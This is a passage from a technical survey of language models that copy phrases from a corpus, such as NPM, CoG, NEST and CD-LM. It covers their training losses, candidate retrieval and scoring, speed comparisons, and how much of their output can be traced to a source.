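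where $p_s$ is the vector of the chosen occurrence and $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of negatives. The paper prints only the fraction, but InfoNCE, the loss it names, includes the negative logarithm. The full objective adds a weighted next-token loss.

Some of the negatives are the other phrases in the batch. The rest, called hard negatives, are phrases that the model retrieved for the same prefix but that are not the target. Hard negatives are the most useful because the model confuses them with the right answer. Cao and colleagues remove from $\mathcal{N}$ any phrase that matches the beginning of the true continuation. This excludes "want" and "want to" when the target is the longer phrase, as well as other occurrences of the target itself. "Need" still counts as wrong, although "when you need" would be a good way to continue.

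In effect, this loss rewards closeness to one selected occurrence and ignores other copies of the right words. The initial selection comes from BM25 and the DensePhrases encoder. Later selections come from the model's own ranking, which still relies on DensePhrases vectors because Cao and colleagues train only the prefix encoder. The model can learn which existing phrase vectors suit a prefix, but it can't learn a new way to distinguish two occurrences.

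None of the three losses tests whether the source document supports the sentence the model is writing, and this limits what a copied phrase can explain. For example, a text about a song counts as the source of "a powerful message" in a sentence about flags because the words are identical and the contexts are similar enough.

### How much self-reinforcement changes

Cao and colleagues compared versions of the model trained with zero, one and two rounds of self-reinforcement. Coherence in the table below measures how poorly a separate language model, OPT-2.7B, predicts the generated text, so lower is better. The last column averages the accuracies they report for five sets of multiple-choice questions.

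| | MAUVE | Coherence | Mean accuracy on questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-reinforcement | 7.86 | 4.14 | 30.9% |
| One round | 64.49 | 3.23 | 30.7% |
| Two rounds | 81.58 | 3.25 | 30.8% |

Self-reinforcement greatly improves free writing. When trained only on the hand-designed targets, the model produces text far less like human writing than the ordinary GPT-2 model trained for comparison, which scores 42.61. Repetition does not explain this failure, because the diversity score is highest without self-reinforcement. Rounds after the second brought no noticeable improvement.

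Scores on the five question sets change by at most 1.1 points between the first row and the last, and three get slightly worse. The way the tests work probably explains much of the difference between these results and those for generated text. In the question tests, the model scores prewritten answers by adding up the probabilities of the different ways to build each one, so it never has to commit to a phrase. When the model writes, a badly chosen phrase of several words enters the prefix and affects everything that follows.

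It is less clear which part of the procedure produces the gain. The retrieval step in self-reinforcement supplies both new targets and hard negatives. A model trained without self-reinforcement presumably lacked both, so the jump from 7.86 to 64.49 could owe as much to better negatives as to better targets. Cao and colleagues do not report a test that keeps the original targets and adds only the hard negatives, which would separate the two effects. The work is also difficult to repeat. Liu and colleagues left the model out of their comparison because no code was available.

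### Are partly right answers wrong?

Methods differ on whether to penalise a model for choosing a shorter version of the target phrase, such as "want" when the target is "want to". CoG penalises shorter versions, Cao and colleagues exempt them, and Liu and colleagues deliberately seek them out as negatives. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with only the phrases in the batch as negatives had trouble telling a phrase from its own beginning, or from a longer phrase that started with it. They therefore added both shorter and longer versions to the negatives. To find longer versions, they used the phrase's continuation in the training text or had GPT-2 extend it.

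For the model trained on random runs of words, this lowered perplexity from 17.0 to 8.0. Liu and colleagues conclude that strong negatives are crucial to the quality of the text. The other scores support this less clearly, since MAUVE rose only from 24.7 to 25.7 and diversity fell from 64 to 47. As they note, repetitive text tends to have low perplexity, so repetition may explain part of the drop in perplexity.

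It is also possible to avoid choosing a single target. Panthaplackel, Allamanis and Brockschmidt (2021), in *Copy That! Editing Sequences by Copying Spans*, built a model that edits a text by copying runs of tokens from the original and adding new ones. Their loss adds up every sequence of steps that produces the correct output. If $o_{:k}$ is the output up to position $k$ and $o_{k:}$ the remainder, the probability of the remainder is

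$$p(o_{k:} \mid o_{:k}) = \sum_{a} q(a \mid o_{:k}) \; p(o_{k+\ell:} \mid o_{:k+\ell})$$

where $a$ runs over all the correct next steps, $q$ is the probability of taking that step, and $\ell$ is the number of tokens it adds. A computer can work this out from the end of the text backwards, reusing the results for shorter remainders, so it doesn't have to list every path.

Training on the summed probability of all paths to a text favours long copies but doesn't require them. If a model gives each correct step a probability of 0.9, it copies four tokens with probability 0.9 in one step, but with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, in four steps. Training therefore favours the single step, but only if the model can make it reliably.

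Panthaplackel and colleagues also tried simpler losses. When they rewarded any correct next step and ignored the rest of the path, the model mostly copied one token at a time. Training it to copy the longest possible match, as CoG does, also gave substantially worse results than adding up all the paths. The full method exactly reproduced 78.1 percent of small Wikipedia edits in a test set, compared with 67.8 percent for a version that could copy only single tokens.

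These results are evidence against both always preferring longer phrases and ignoring length. But the method is much easier to apply when the source is one short document. In one of their editing tasks, adding up the paths took 65 percent more time than computing the step probabilities alone. With a whole corpus, the sum would require scoring every matching occurrence at every position. Cao and colleagues add up paths when they score a given text, but only over the phrases a search has returned.

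In *When Copying Is Hard* (2026), the system first decides whether to copy, and a separate small network then predicts how many tokens to take from the source. A checking step can shorten the copy. The network predicts the logarithm of the length because copy lengths are so unevenly distributed that predicting them directly would be unstable.

Copying single tokens from the prompt removes most of these difficulties. In the models of Godey and Artzi, each copy is one token long, so there is no boundary to define. If a name occurs five times in the context, the model adds up the probabilities of pointing to all five places. The ordinary next-token loss alone can then teach the model when and where to copy, without labelled copies. This sum can cover every position in a training context of about 4,000 tokens, but not in a corpus the size of Wikipedia.

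## Finding and choosing the phrase

Once the encoder is trained and the corpus vectors are stored, the model has to choose a phrase. A corpus such as English Wikipedia contains billions of phrases, so NPM, CoG, and Cao and colleagues' model each fetch a limited set of candidates and score only those, instead of comparing the query vector with every phrase. They differ in how they fetch candidates and how they treat a phrase that occurs many times, and either difference can change which phrase the model chooses.

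### How NPM fills a blank

In Min and colleagues' illustration, NPM has to fill the blank in "Hagios Demetrios is located in ___". The corpus contains a headset review and a passage that calls Saint Demetrius the patron saint of Thessaloniki. NPM puts its two markers in the blank, and the encoder returns the vectors $q^s$ and $q^e$. If training has worked, $q^s$ lies close to the first of the four tokens in "Thessaloniki" and $q^e$ close to the last. The system runs one nearest-neighbour search for the start token and another for the end token, and the answer is the text from the start token through the end token.

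The two searches can return tokens from different passages. For example, the best start could be the first token of "Thessaloniki", while the best end is in the name of another city in another article. To avoid such mismatches, the system takes the $k$ tokens closest to $q^s$ and builds phrases forward from each one, with lengths from one token up to a maximum $l$. It then builds phrases backward in the same way from the $k$ tokens closest to $q^e$. Every candidate is therefore a continuous run of text from the corpus.

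The result is a list of up to $2kl$ candidates. For classification, Min and colleagues set $k$ to 4,096, so a maximum length of ten tokens, for example, would give at most 81,920 candidates. A phrase gets onto the list if either its first or last token is among the nearest neighbours, and the system then scores both ends.

The searches are approximate. Min and colleagues use FAISS, a software library for vector search, with an index that links each vector to some of its neighbours. The search follows these links towards the query and compares the query only with the vectors it reaches. This saves a lot of time, but the search can miss the true nearest neighbour.

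### Adding up the occurrences

NPM does not simply pick the best candidate on the list. It groups candidates that consist of the same words and adds up their scores. If $t_{i:j}$ is the corpus text from position $i$ to position $j$, and $c_i$ is the vector of the token at position $i$, the score of a string $v$ is

$$\text{score}(v) = \sum_{i \le j,\; t_{i:j} = v} \Bigl( \exp(\text{sim}(q^s, c_i)) + \exp(\text{sim}(q^e, c_j)) \Bigr)$$

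The sum covers every place where the string occurs, and the string with the highest total fills the blank.

Suppose string A occurs twice, each time with a similarity of 1.0 at both its start and its end, and string B occurs once, with a similarity of 1.5 at both ends. Each occurrence of A contributes $e^{1.0} + e^{1.0}$, or about 5.4, for a total of 10.9. The occurrence of B contributes $e^{1.5} + e^{1.5}$, or about 9.0. NPM therefore outputs A, even though B's occurrence matches the query best. Because A's score combines two occurrences, the output may have no single source.

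The search can reverse this result. If $k$ were 1, each search would find only B, so A would never enter the list. Only occurrences among the nearest neighbours add to a string's total, so thousands of mediocre matches outside that set don't raise the total of a common string.

The outcome also depends on how the start and end similarities are combined, which Min and colleagues describe inconsistently. The formula above, from the main text, takes the exponential of each similarity and adds the results. In the appendix, they treat the start and end as one long vector, which puts both similarities into a single exponent, $\exp(\text{sim}(q^s, c_i) + \text{sim}(q^e, c_j))$. For classification, they also divide the similarities by a "temperature" of 5. The table applies each rule to the same two strings.

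| Scoring rule | A, twice at 1.0 | B, once at 1.5 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate exponentials | 10.9 | 9.0 | A |
| Single exponent | 14.8 | 20.1 | B |
| Single exponent, temperature 5 | 3.0 | 1.8 | A |

How much repetition matters depends on the gaps between similarities. With separate exponentials and no temperature, an occurrence that scores 3 points higher at both ends outweighs 20 weaker ones, because $e^3$ is about 20. With a temperature of 5, a 3-point lead at one end multiplies that end's exponential by only 1.8. The scores for "torch" quoted earlier differ by several points, so without a temperature, repetition probably changes which phrase is chosen only when the scores are fairly close.

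Adding the start and end terms also lets a very good start make up for a poor end. Suppose one phrase has a start similarity of 3 and an end similarity of 0, and another has 2 for both. If each similarity is exponentiated separately and the results are added, the first phrase scores 21.1 and the second 14.8. If the similarities are added before exponentiating, the second phrase scores higher, 54.6 to 20.1.

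NPM's training is stricter than the formula in the main text. The training loss adds the logarithms of the start and end fractions, which is equivalent to multiplying them, so a poor end gives a high loss however good the start is. The single exponent is closer to the training loss because it multiplies the start and end terms of each occurrence.

The addition also makes it harder to stop at the right token. Every occurrence of "Thessaloniki" includes its first token, so that token alone gets a start score at least as high as the full name's. The full name can score higher overall only if its last token matches $q^e$ well enough to make up the difference.

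To classify a review as positive or negative, for example, NPM appends "It was" and a blank. Each label has a list of words, such as "awesome" and "great" for positive and "terrible" and "broken" for negative. NPM scores each label by summing over all retrieved occurrences of all the words on its list, and these occurrences can come from thousands of places in other people's reviews.

### Narrowing the search

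For factual questions, NPM first uses BM25 to select the three Wikipedia passages that best match the words of the question. It then compares its two query vectors with every token in those passages, rather than with every token in Wikipedia.

This step more than doubles NPM's accuracy on LAMA T-REx, a test of factual knowledge with sentences such as "AVCDH is owned by", followed by a blank. NPM gives exactly the right answer 34.5 percent of the time with the three-passage limit and 16.1 percent without it. Min and colleagues suggest two reasons. Word search and vector search may pick up different clues, and three passages are few enough to compare exactly instead of approximately. An exact vector search of the full corpus would help separate these explanations, but they do not report one.

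The limit to three passages changes what the test measures, because a standard keyword search now does most of the searching. If each passage is as long as the training sequences, the three contain at most 768 of Wikipedia's 810 million tokens, and NPM has to pick the right phrase from about a page and a half of text. Adding up occurrences also matters less, because few strings recur in so little text, apart from names that the passages repeat.

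It also weakens the case for storing so many vectors. An encoder could process three passages when a question arrives, so in these tests keeping 1.4 TB on disk mainly saves time. Min and colleagues leave removing the keyword search to future work, and note that DensePhrases did without the keyword search that DenSPI had relied on.

CoG narrows the search by topic. DPR, the neural search system that also prepares CoG's training data, finds the 1,024 documents closest to the prefix, and CoG collects the vectors of the phrases in them. On the WikiText-103 test set, Lan and colleagues count 950,942 phrases on average, to which CoG adds its 50,257 vocabulary tokens. CoG chooses from about a million candidates at every step, some twenty times as many as an ordinary GPT-2 model.

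That comes to about 930 phrases per document. A full passage of 256 tokens would contain 32,896, so either the documents are much shorter or the system limits the length of the phrases it considers.

The model cannot copy a phrase from a document ranked below the top 1,024, however well the phrase would fit. This restriction matters because a suitable phrase can come from a text on a different topic. In the flag-burning example, both sources for "a powerful message" were about songs, and a search for documents similar to a text about flag burning might well miss them.

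Cao and colleagues' model instead compares the prefix vector with the entire phrase table at every step, again using FAISS, and keeps the 128 best matches. Searching all 137 million phrases is practical partly because the rules on grammar and frequency have removed most of the others. This model therefore also restricts its choices, but it does so when the table is built, without using the prefix. It can copy a grammatical phrase from any document if the phrase passed the filter. CoG is limited to the documents it retrieves, but it can copy ungrammatical fragments from them.

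The number of candidates seems to matter little for answering questions. Cao and colleagues varied it from 1 to 1,024, and the average accuracy on their five question sets stayed between 30.0 and 30.8 percent. Accuracy was highest with 48 candidates and slightly lower with more than 128. Cao and colleagues do not report the same comparison for free writing, where a longer list could matter more because the model chooses its next phrase from that list.

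### Picking one candidate

CoG and the model by Cao and colleagues treat each occurrence of a phrase as a separate candidate. With greedy search, CoG picks the occurrence with the highest score. In the earlier example, with the similarities as dot products, B scores 3.0 and each occurrence of A scores 2.0, so CoG picks B, whereas NPM's main formula picks A.

CoG can also choose by nucleus sampling. The system applies the softmax to all the candidates, keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to 95 percent, and draws one of these at random. If the two occurrences of A and the one of B were the only candidates, each occurrence of A would have a probability of 21 percent and B would have 58 percent, so the output would be A about 42 percent of the time. Repetition therefore makes a string more likely to be chosen under sampling, but not under greedy search.

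Cao and colleagues also filter phrases by probability. Their model applies the softmax to its 128 candidates and discards any phrase with a probability below 0.4. At most two phrases can pass at any step, since three such probabilities would add up to more than 1. If none passes, the model uses a vocabulary token.

The threshold may exclude a likely phrase when its probability is split among several occurrences. Suppose three occurrences of one phrase each have a probability of 0.3. The model discards all three, although the phrase has a total probability of 0.9. Adding the probabilities of identical phrases before applying the threshold would prevent this, but Cao and colleagues do not describe such a step.

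Lowering the threshold speeds up writing because the model accepts more phrases and needs fewer steps, but it also raises the risk of a badly chosen phrase.

### The probability of a whole text

In multiple-choice tests, the model attaches each prewritten answer to the question and scores it by adding the probabilities of all the ways to build it. The probability of each way is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

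Cao and colleagues illustrate this with "The Moon rises". They list three ways to build the sentence, but a fourth is possible if the table also contains "Moon rises". Suppose that at the beginning of the text, "The" has a probability of 0.2, "The Moon" 0.1 and the full sentence 0.02. After "The", the model gives "Moon" a probability of 0.3 and "Moon rises" 0.1. After "The Moon", it gives "rises" 0.25. The four ways then contribute as follows:

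| Steps | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The + Moon + rises | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25 | 0.015 |
| The Moon + rises | 0.1 × 0.25 | 0.025 |
| The + Moon rises | 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.020 |
| The Moon rises | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Total | | 0.080 |

Generating the sentence word by word contributes less than a fifth of its total probability. If a phrase occurred several times, each occurrence would also add to the total, because it is another way to produce the same text.

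Listing every possibility quickly becomes impractical. A text of 20 tokens has 524,288 possible divisions. Fortunately, the system can work from left to right and store one number for each position. If $P(j)$ is the total probability of the first $j$ tokens, and $P(0) = 1$, then

$$P(j) = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} P(i) \; p(x_{i+1:j} \mid x_{1:i})$$

where $x_{i+1:j}$ is the phrase that runs from token $i+1$ to token $j$. In the example, $P(1)$ is 0.2. Then $P(2)$ is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1, which is 0.16, and $P(3)$ is 0.16 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.02, which is again 0.08. For 20 tokens, the sum needs at most 210 products instead of half a million paths. It is the same kind of shortcut that Panthaplackel and colleagues use in training, except that theirs runs from the end of the text backwards.

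The shortcut works only if the probability of the next phrase depends on the text so far and not on how the model divided that text into phrases, as Buckman and Neubig (2018) explain in *Neural Lattice Language Models*. Their networks read a phrase as one unit, so "The Moon" leaves the network in a different state from "The" followed by "Moon". An exact sum would have to track every division separately, so they tried several approximations, such as averaging the states, weighted by the probability of each division. Picking one division at random worked badly because the model settled early in training on dividing every sentence into single tokens.

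Cao and colleagues' model and CoG meet the condition because they split each copied phrase back into tokens before the prefix encoder reads it, so the same text always produces the same prefix vector. Liu and colleagues' model feeds each phrase back as a single unit, so this sum would not be exact for it.

Even Cao and colleagues' model only approximates the probability of a text, because any phrase the search misses adds nothing to it. Vocabulary tokens presumably remain available when the model scores a text, since its accuracy barely changes when they keep one candidate instead of 128. Taken literally, though, their description would give a probability of zero to any text containing a token outside the 128 candidates.

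A retrieved phrase can make an answer more likely. For example, one medical question describes a 16-year-old girl who has no friends and prefers to read alone. At the end of the question, the search returns "Schizoid personality disorder" from a passage about a lack of interest in social relationships. This phrase is one of the possible answers, so the model can produce that answer in one step as well as token by token, which raises the answer's total probability. The search also returns "Schizotypal personality disorder", but that is not one of the options, so it doesn't raise the probability of any of them.

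### How long the search takes

Copying saves time by adding several tokens in one step, but each step takes longer because the model has more candidates to choose from. Published timings differ on which effect is larger.

Lan and colleagues gave each model 32 tokens of a Wikipedia article and timed how long it took to write 128 more. With greedy search, CoG took 1.29 seconds and an ordinary GPT-2 model took 1.32. With nucleus sampling, CoG was slightly slower, at 1.54 seconds against 1.48. These times exclude encoding the phrases, which the system does in advance.

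Cao and colleagues found CoG 4.4 times slower than an ordinary model. They also had the models write 128 tokens, but prompted them with 128 tokens from MiniPile. The table below gives the time each system took relative to an ordinary GPT-2 model in the same experiment. RETRO is a model that reads retrieved passages through additional attention layers. The figures from Lan and colleagues are for greedy search, and those for legal text are relative to a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on such texts.

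| Timed by | Text | CoG | RETRO | kNN-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | WikiText-103 | 0.98 | 3.33 | 7.85 |
| Liu and colleagues | WikiText-103 | 0.95 | 4.03 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Legal text | 1.36 | 5.61 | – |
| Cao and colleagues | MiniPile | 4.40 | 1.51 | 6.29 |

The conflict is odd because Deng Cai is an author of both the CoG paper and the one that found CoG so slow. Cao and colleagues attribute the delay to extracting all the phrases from the retrieved documents, applying the softmax to them and sampling. But Lan and colleagues' version also applies the softmax when it samples, to about a million candidates, and takes only 4 percent longer than GPT-2. A likelier cause is that Cao and colleagues included work that Lan and colleagues did in advance, such as encoding the documents, although Cao and colleagues don't say so.

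Reported timings conflict for both CoG and RETRO. Lan and colleagues found RETRO more than three times slower than CoG, while Cao and colleagues found it almost three times faster. Differences in hardware, software or corpus size may therefore have affected the whole comparison.

Liu and colleagues independently come close to Lan and colleagues' result on the same kind of text. On legal documents, they find CoG about a third slower than an ordinary model, still far from 4.4 times slower. CoG seems able to roughly match the speed of an ordinary model of its size when the phrase vectors are ready to use. Nobody has shown that it can match that speed with a corpus too large to keep in memory.

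The lengths of the copied phrases suggest how CoG's fewer steps offset the longer time each step takes. With greedy search, the phrases average about 1.8 tokens. If that average counts vocabulary tokens as phrases of length one, CoG writes 128 tokens in about 71 steps, and each step takes nearly 1.8 times as long as a GPT-2 step.

Cao and colleagues' model takes 1.29 times as long as an ordinary one. It was the fastest of the retrieval models in their comparison, but CoG had a lower ratio in Lan and colleagues' timings. Part of the delay may come from how both models read their own output. Liu and colleagues point out that splitting a copied phrase into tokens and feeding them back one at a time can slow a model down, even if it chose the phrase in one step.

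Their alternative, feeding the phrase back as one unit, took 10 percent less time than GPT-2 on WikiText-103. With TinyLlama, a model of 1.1 billion parameters, it cut the time by 22 percent, from 4.92 to 3.82 seconds. The larger saving makes sense if the time spent handling phrases grows more slowly than the time spent running the model, because each skipped step then saves more time. But on legal text, where the system retrieved 512 documents instead of 32, it was 7 percent slower than a fine-tuned GPT-2.

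NPM fills blanks, so Min and colleagues measure its speed in queries per second on a single GPU. On Subj, a test of telling review sentences from plot-summary sentences, NPM handled 7.63 queries per second with a corpus of 15 million tokens. RoBERTa, which is the same size and does no search, handled 36.36. The search makes NPM almost five times slower, although Min and colleagues used FAISS's default settings and expect tuning to improve the speed.

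NPM's speed compares better with that of larger models. On Natural Questions, with all of Wikipedia as its corpus and BM25 to select the passages, NPM answered 4.52 questions per second. OPT-6.7B, an ordinary model 19 times its size, answered 0.18 per second on its own and 0.12 with retrieved passages in its prompt. With those passages, it was about as accurate as NPM.

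## How much of the output is really copied

A copying model can cite sources only for phrases it copies from its corpus, not for tokens it generates from its vocabulary. The attribution ratio is the share of output tokens that the model copied from the corpus, and therefore the share for which it can cite a source. If a model writes 128 tokens and copies 96 of them, the ratio is 75 percent.

NPM copies 100 percent of its output because it has no fixed vocabulary, but it only fills in blanks. Every design covered here that writes free text keeps a fixed vocabulary, and the copied share varies widely across these designs, even between versions of the same system.

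### Ordinary tokens in the phrase table

CoG chooses from a single list of candidates that contains both phrases and vocabulary tokens, with no separate mechanism for deciding whether to copy. Lan and colleagues treat the tokens as phrases of length one without any context. In one of their examples, CoG takes the punctuation after the film title "The Man Trap" from the vocabulary, and several steps later copies "Magic Roundabout television series" from a related document.

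When no phrase fits, CoG's 1,024 retrieved documents rarely lack the needed word, since they contain plenty of commas and most common words. But the word may not appear there in a context that resembles the text so far. A vocabulary token avoids this problem because its vector doesn't depend on context.

Cao and colleagues' model could hardly write a paragraph without the vocabulary tokens in its table. All its phrases have at least two words, so a lone "the" or a comma between two phrases has to come from the vocabulary.

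### Counting steps and counting tokens

Lan and colleagues report how long CoG's phrases are on the WikiText-103 test set. The percentages below are shares of all the phrases chosen.

| Length in tokens | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 58.3% | 19.5% | 12.1% | 5.6% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Nucleus sampling | 43.4% | 21.9% | 18.1% | 9.0% | 4.8% | 2.8% |

The 58 percent figure for single tokens makes CoG look more like an ordinary model than it is, because it counts a five-token phrase the same as a single token. Single tokens make up only about 32 percent of the text under greedy search and 20 percent under sampling. The remaining 68 and 80 percent must come from the corpus, because the vocabulary has no entries longer than one token.

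These percentages are lower limits for CoG's attribution ratio if the statistics cover every step. Lan and colleagues describe them as lengths of "the copied phrases", and if that excludes vocabulary tokens, the ratio can't be calculated from them. Lan and colleagues also don't report how many of the single tokens came from the corpus. Probably few did, because the program that prepares CoG's training data labels single tokens as vocabulary tokens. This evidence is not conclusive, because the same program never picks two-token phrases as targets, yet CoG outputs many of them.

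The shares for the listed lengths add up to about 100 percent in both rows, so phrases longer than six tokens must be very rare or absent from the count. The Dune example, in which CoG copies three phrases of eight words or more, is therefore far from typical.

Sampling probably copies more than greedy search because the list holds, on average, about 19 phrases for every vocabulary token. Thousands of phrases with small probabilities can together outweigh a likely token in a random draw, but greedy search always picks the token if it scores highest.

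Cao and colleagues use the probability threshold described earlier to control how much the model copies. They report the result as a token rate, and the model gets its best MAUVE score at a rate of about 0.89. At lower rates, the model copies more, but badly chosen phrases make the text worse.

A rate of 0.89 could mean different things for attribution, because the paper defines it only as the "proportion of tokens" used in writing. If it refers to the finished text, the model copies 11 percent of its output. If it refers to steps, then 100 steps add 89 single tokens and 11 phrases. Each phrase has at least two tokens, so at least 22 of 111 tokens, or 20 percent, are copied. With an average of four tokens per phrase, the share would be 33 percent. On either count, the model probably writes best when most of its text has no source.

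Cao and colleagues report that the model's MAUVE score stays high even when it uses no phrases (a token rate of 1), and suggest that their training also improves ordinary token prediction. A high MAUVE score is therefore no evidence that copying made the text good. They also say the text is less factual without phrases, but give no figure for this. Their multiple-choice results are consistent with this, with accuracy on one set of science questions falling from 36.3 to 23.7 percent when the model can't use phrases.

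### NEST: copying with a large model

CoG and the model by Cao and colleagues are both built on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. NEST adds copying to a much larger model without further training. Li and colleagues tested it with the Llama-2-Chat models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. When NEST doesn't copy, it falls back on the chat model, which can write the whole text by itself.

NEST stores no phrase vectors. When a question arrives, a search engine fetches 40 passages of fewer than 200 tokens each from Wikipedia. Llama then computes a vector for every position in them, which gives a temporary datastore of at most 8,000 entries. The permanent index covers whole passages and takes up only about 12 GB, but Llama has to process the retrieved passages anew for each question.

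At every step, NEST finds up to 1,024 nearest neighbours in this datastore and mixes their next tokens with Llama's own prediction, as kNN-LM does. kNN-LM uses the same mixing weight everywhere. NEST calculates a new one at each step from how clearly the best match stands out:

$$\lambda_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{d_{\min}/d_{\max} - \alpha}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ are the squared distances to the nearest and farthest retrieved neighbours, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For Wikipedia, $\alpha$ is 0.3 and $\tau$ is 0.1. The weight $\lambda_t$ applies to Llama's prediction, the reverse of the kNN-LM formula given earlier, so a high value gives the retrieved text little weight.

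Suppose the nearest neighbour is at a distance of 20 and the farthest at 100. The ratio is 0.2, which gives a $\lambda_t$ of 0.27, and the neighbours get 73 percent of the weight. If the nearest is at 50 instead, $\lambda_t$ rises to 0.88 and Llama's prediction gets 88 percent of the weight.

NEST then takes the most likely token from the mixture. Several neighbours may have contributed to that token's probability, and their passages continue differently. NEST picks the neighbour with the highest probability and treats its passage as the source. Suppose the token is "American", with three neighbours that have probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, while Llama gives it 0.20. With the first weight from the example above, the token's total probability is 0.27 × 0.20 + 0.73 × 0.50, or about 0.42. The chosen passage contributed 0.73 × 0.30, or about 0.22. The reader sees one source, although nearly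 half of the token's probability came from elsewhere.

If $\lambda_t$ is above 0.5, NEST outputs only the one token. Otherwise it also proposes the next words of the chosen passage, up to a span of 64 tokens. With the Wikipedia settings, it proposes these extra words when the nearest neighbour's squared distance is at most 30 percent of the farthest one's.

Few passages fit for 64 tokens in a row, so NEST checks the span and cuts it off at the first unsuitable token. The method comes from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them all at once. In NEST, the draft comes from the corpus. The probability of accepting token $w_i$ is

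$$\min\!\left(1,\; \frac{p(w_i)}{\gamma \cdot \max_w p(w)}\right)$$

where $p$ is the mixed probability after all the earlier tokens of the span, and $\gamma$ sets how strict the check is. In the greedy version that Li and colleagues use in their experiments, a token stays if this value exceeds 0.5. If the check rejects a token, NEST drops the rest of the span and chooses one replacement from the mixture. If the whole span passes, NEST carries on copying from the same passage. It also blocks accepted text from further use, so that the answer doesn't repeat the same sentence.

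This check is weaker than it may seem because the retrieved neighbours also raise the probabilities it uses, so the span is not tested on Llama's probabilities alone. The value of $\gamma$ can also be very small, as the next table shows.

### A ratio that depends on the settings

Li and colleagues measured the attribution ratio on Natural Questions and on short biographies, using a different $\gamma$ for each model size. The third column, derived from the acceptance rule, shows how many times more likely the best alternative must be than the copied token before NEST rejects the copy.

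| Llama-2-Chat | $\gamma$ | Rejects when the best alternative is | Copied, questions | Copied, biographies | Mean span in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.0005 | 4,000 times likelier | 93.4% | 95.5% | 18.4 and 27.9 |
| 13B | 0.005 | 400 times likelier | 52.4% | 53.9% | 4.4 and 10.6 |
| 70B | 0.05 | 40 times likelier | 58.8% | 58.6% | 4.3 and 7.0 |

The smallest model's very high ratios coincide with a check that lets almost anything through. Strictness can't fully explain the ratios, because the 70B model has a stricter check than the 13B model and still copies slightly more. Li and colleagues also tested a version that adds three retrieved passages to the prompt and uses a $\gamma$ of 0.5 for all model sizes. Its ratios range from 33.2 to 80.7 percent and its average span lengths from 3.0 to 11.0 tokens, with no clear relation to model size.

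Li and colleagues chose these settings for the quality of the text. Cao and colleagues' model also wrote best with fairly little copying. Li and colleagues observed that stronger models benefit from rejecting more. If this holds for today's much stronger models, the best setting for quality might leave even less of the text with a source, but nobody has tested this with NEST.

A high ratio does not make a text correct either, because a sentence copied exactly from Wikipedia can be false in a biography of somebody else. With NEST, the 7B model copied 95.5 percent of the text in its biographies from Wikipedia but scored only 38.9 out of 100 on FActScore, which breaks a text into single claims and checks each of them. Without NEST it scored 27.2, so copying did help. Putting the retrieved passages in the prompt raised the score to 56.5, although nothing forced the model to copy from them.

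Copying long spans helps more with tracing sources than with quality. When Li and colleagues added the parts of NEST one at a time to a 7B model, the changing weight raised the biography score on their validation set from 34.8 to 41.6. Extending tokens to spans left the score at 41.6, and checking the spans raised it to 46.8. They keep the extension because without it, neighbouring tokens could come from unrelated passages, and the reader would have a different source for every word or two.

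With the largest model, Llama-2-Chat 70B, NEST also wrote 1.8 times as fast as the model alone, because the model can check a copied span of many tokens in one pass but needs a separate pass for each token it writes itself. As $\gamma$ falls, the average proposed span grows from 5 to 35 tokens and writing gets faster. Li and colleagues ran the test on an internal research version of Llama that they had not optimised for speed, so the gain over a well-tuned system could differ.

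### Chunks that the model wrote itself

A copied phrase need not come from a human author. In *Chunk-Distilled Language Modeling*, Li, Livescu and Zhou (2025) present CD-LM, which stores selected runs of tokens, called chunks, and inserts them as an ordinary model writes. They observe that language models often produce the same runs word for word. For example, once Llama 2 has written "Douglas", it gives the rest of an author's name a very high probability, so generating the name token by token wastes computation.

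Suppose the model has just written "The answer to everything". CD-LM looks only at stored chunks that followed the word "everything". It compares the vector of the preceding text with the vectors of the text that preceded each chunk, and proposes the chunk with the closest match, such as "is 42". If $s$ is the similarity of the two vectors, the probability of accepting the chunk is

$$q = \frac{s - \eta}{1 - \eta}$$

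and zero if $s$ is below the threshold $\eta$. In the experiments, CD-LM accepts a chunk when $q$ passes one half. With an $\eta$ of 0.7, the similarity has to exceed 0.85. CD-LM then outputs the whole chunk, and if it rejects the chunk, the ordinary model writes one token. Unlike NEST, it has no step that shortens a chunk after the first few words. This is less risky than it would be in NEST, because in one of the datastores the chunks average only two to three tokens.

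Li, Livescu and Zhou fill the datastore in three ways, which differ in what a source would be.

A larger model can act as a teacher that chooses which chunks of a corpus to keep. It marks runs of text in which every token has a probability above some limit. In "I love NLP so much!", for instance, it might mark "so much". The chunks are still text from the corpus. With chunks chosen by a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, the perplexity of a small GPT-2 model on WikiText-103 fell from 34.8 to 22.9. But a corpus can itself contain machine-written text, and one used in the experiments consists of conversations between patients and an AI assistant.

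The model can also supply the chunks itself. Li, Livescu and Zhou had each model answer 80 questions five times and extracted chunks from the 400 answers. Tracing one of these chunks leads only to the same model's earlier answer, so if that answer was wrong, the source contains the same error. This version is meant to increase speed. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, it cut the model's passes by 32 percent and the time per token by 15 percent. The test favoured the method because it used the same 80 questions that had produced the datastore.

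In the last version, people provide the chunks. The experiments used linked terms from Alan Turing's Wikipedia page and personal details from invented user profiles. Exact copying is particularly useful for details such as phone numbers, which are useless with one wrong digit. When asked for the personal details, GPT-2 XL gave the right ones 75.7 percent of the time with CD-LM, and 46.4 percent with all the details in its prompt instead. For Llama 2 the difference was small, 77.5 percent with CD-LM and 75.5 percent with the prompt.

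As Li, Livescu and Zhou describe it, the datastore contains each chunk and a vector for the text before it, but no document name. Adding a name would be easy for chunks from a corpus, but for chunks from the model's own answers it would not lead to any outside evidence.

CD-LM's threshold, $\eta$, has much the same effect as the other hybrids' settings. With Llama 2, lowering $\eta$ from 0.9 to 0.6 raised the share of passes saved from 2 to 62 percent. It also reduced the text's overlap with Llama's normal answers from 0.42 to 0.26 on ROUGE, a score of shared wording, and raised its perplexity from 1.2 to 3.9.

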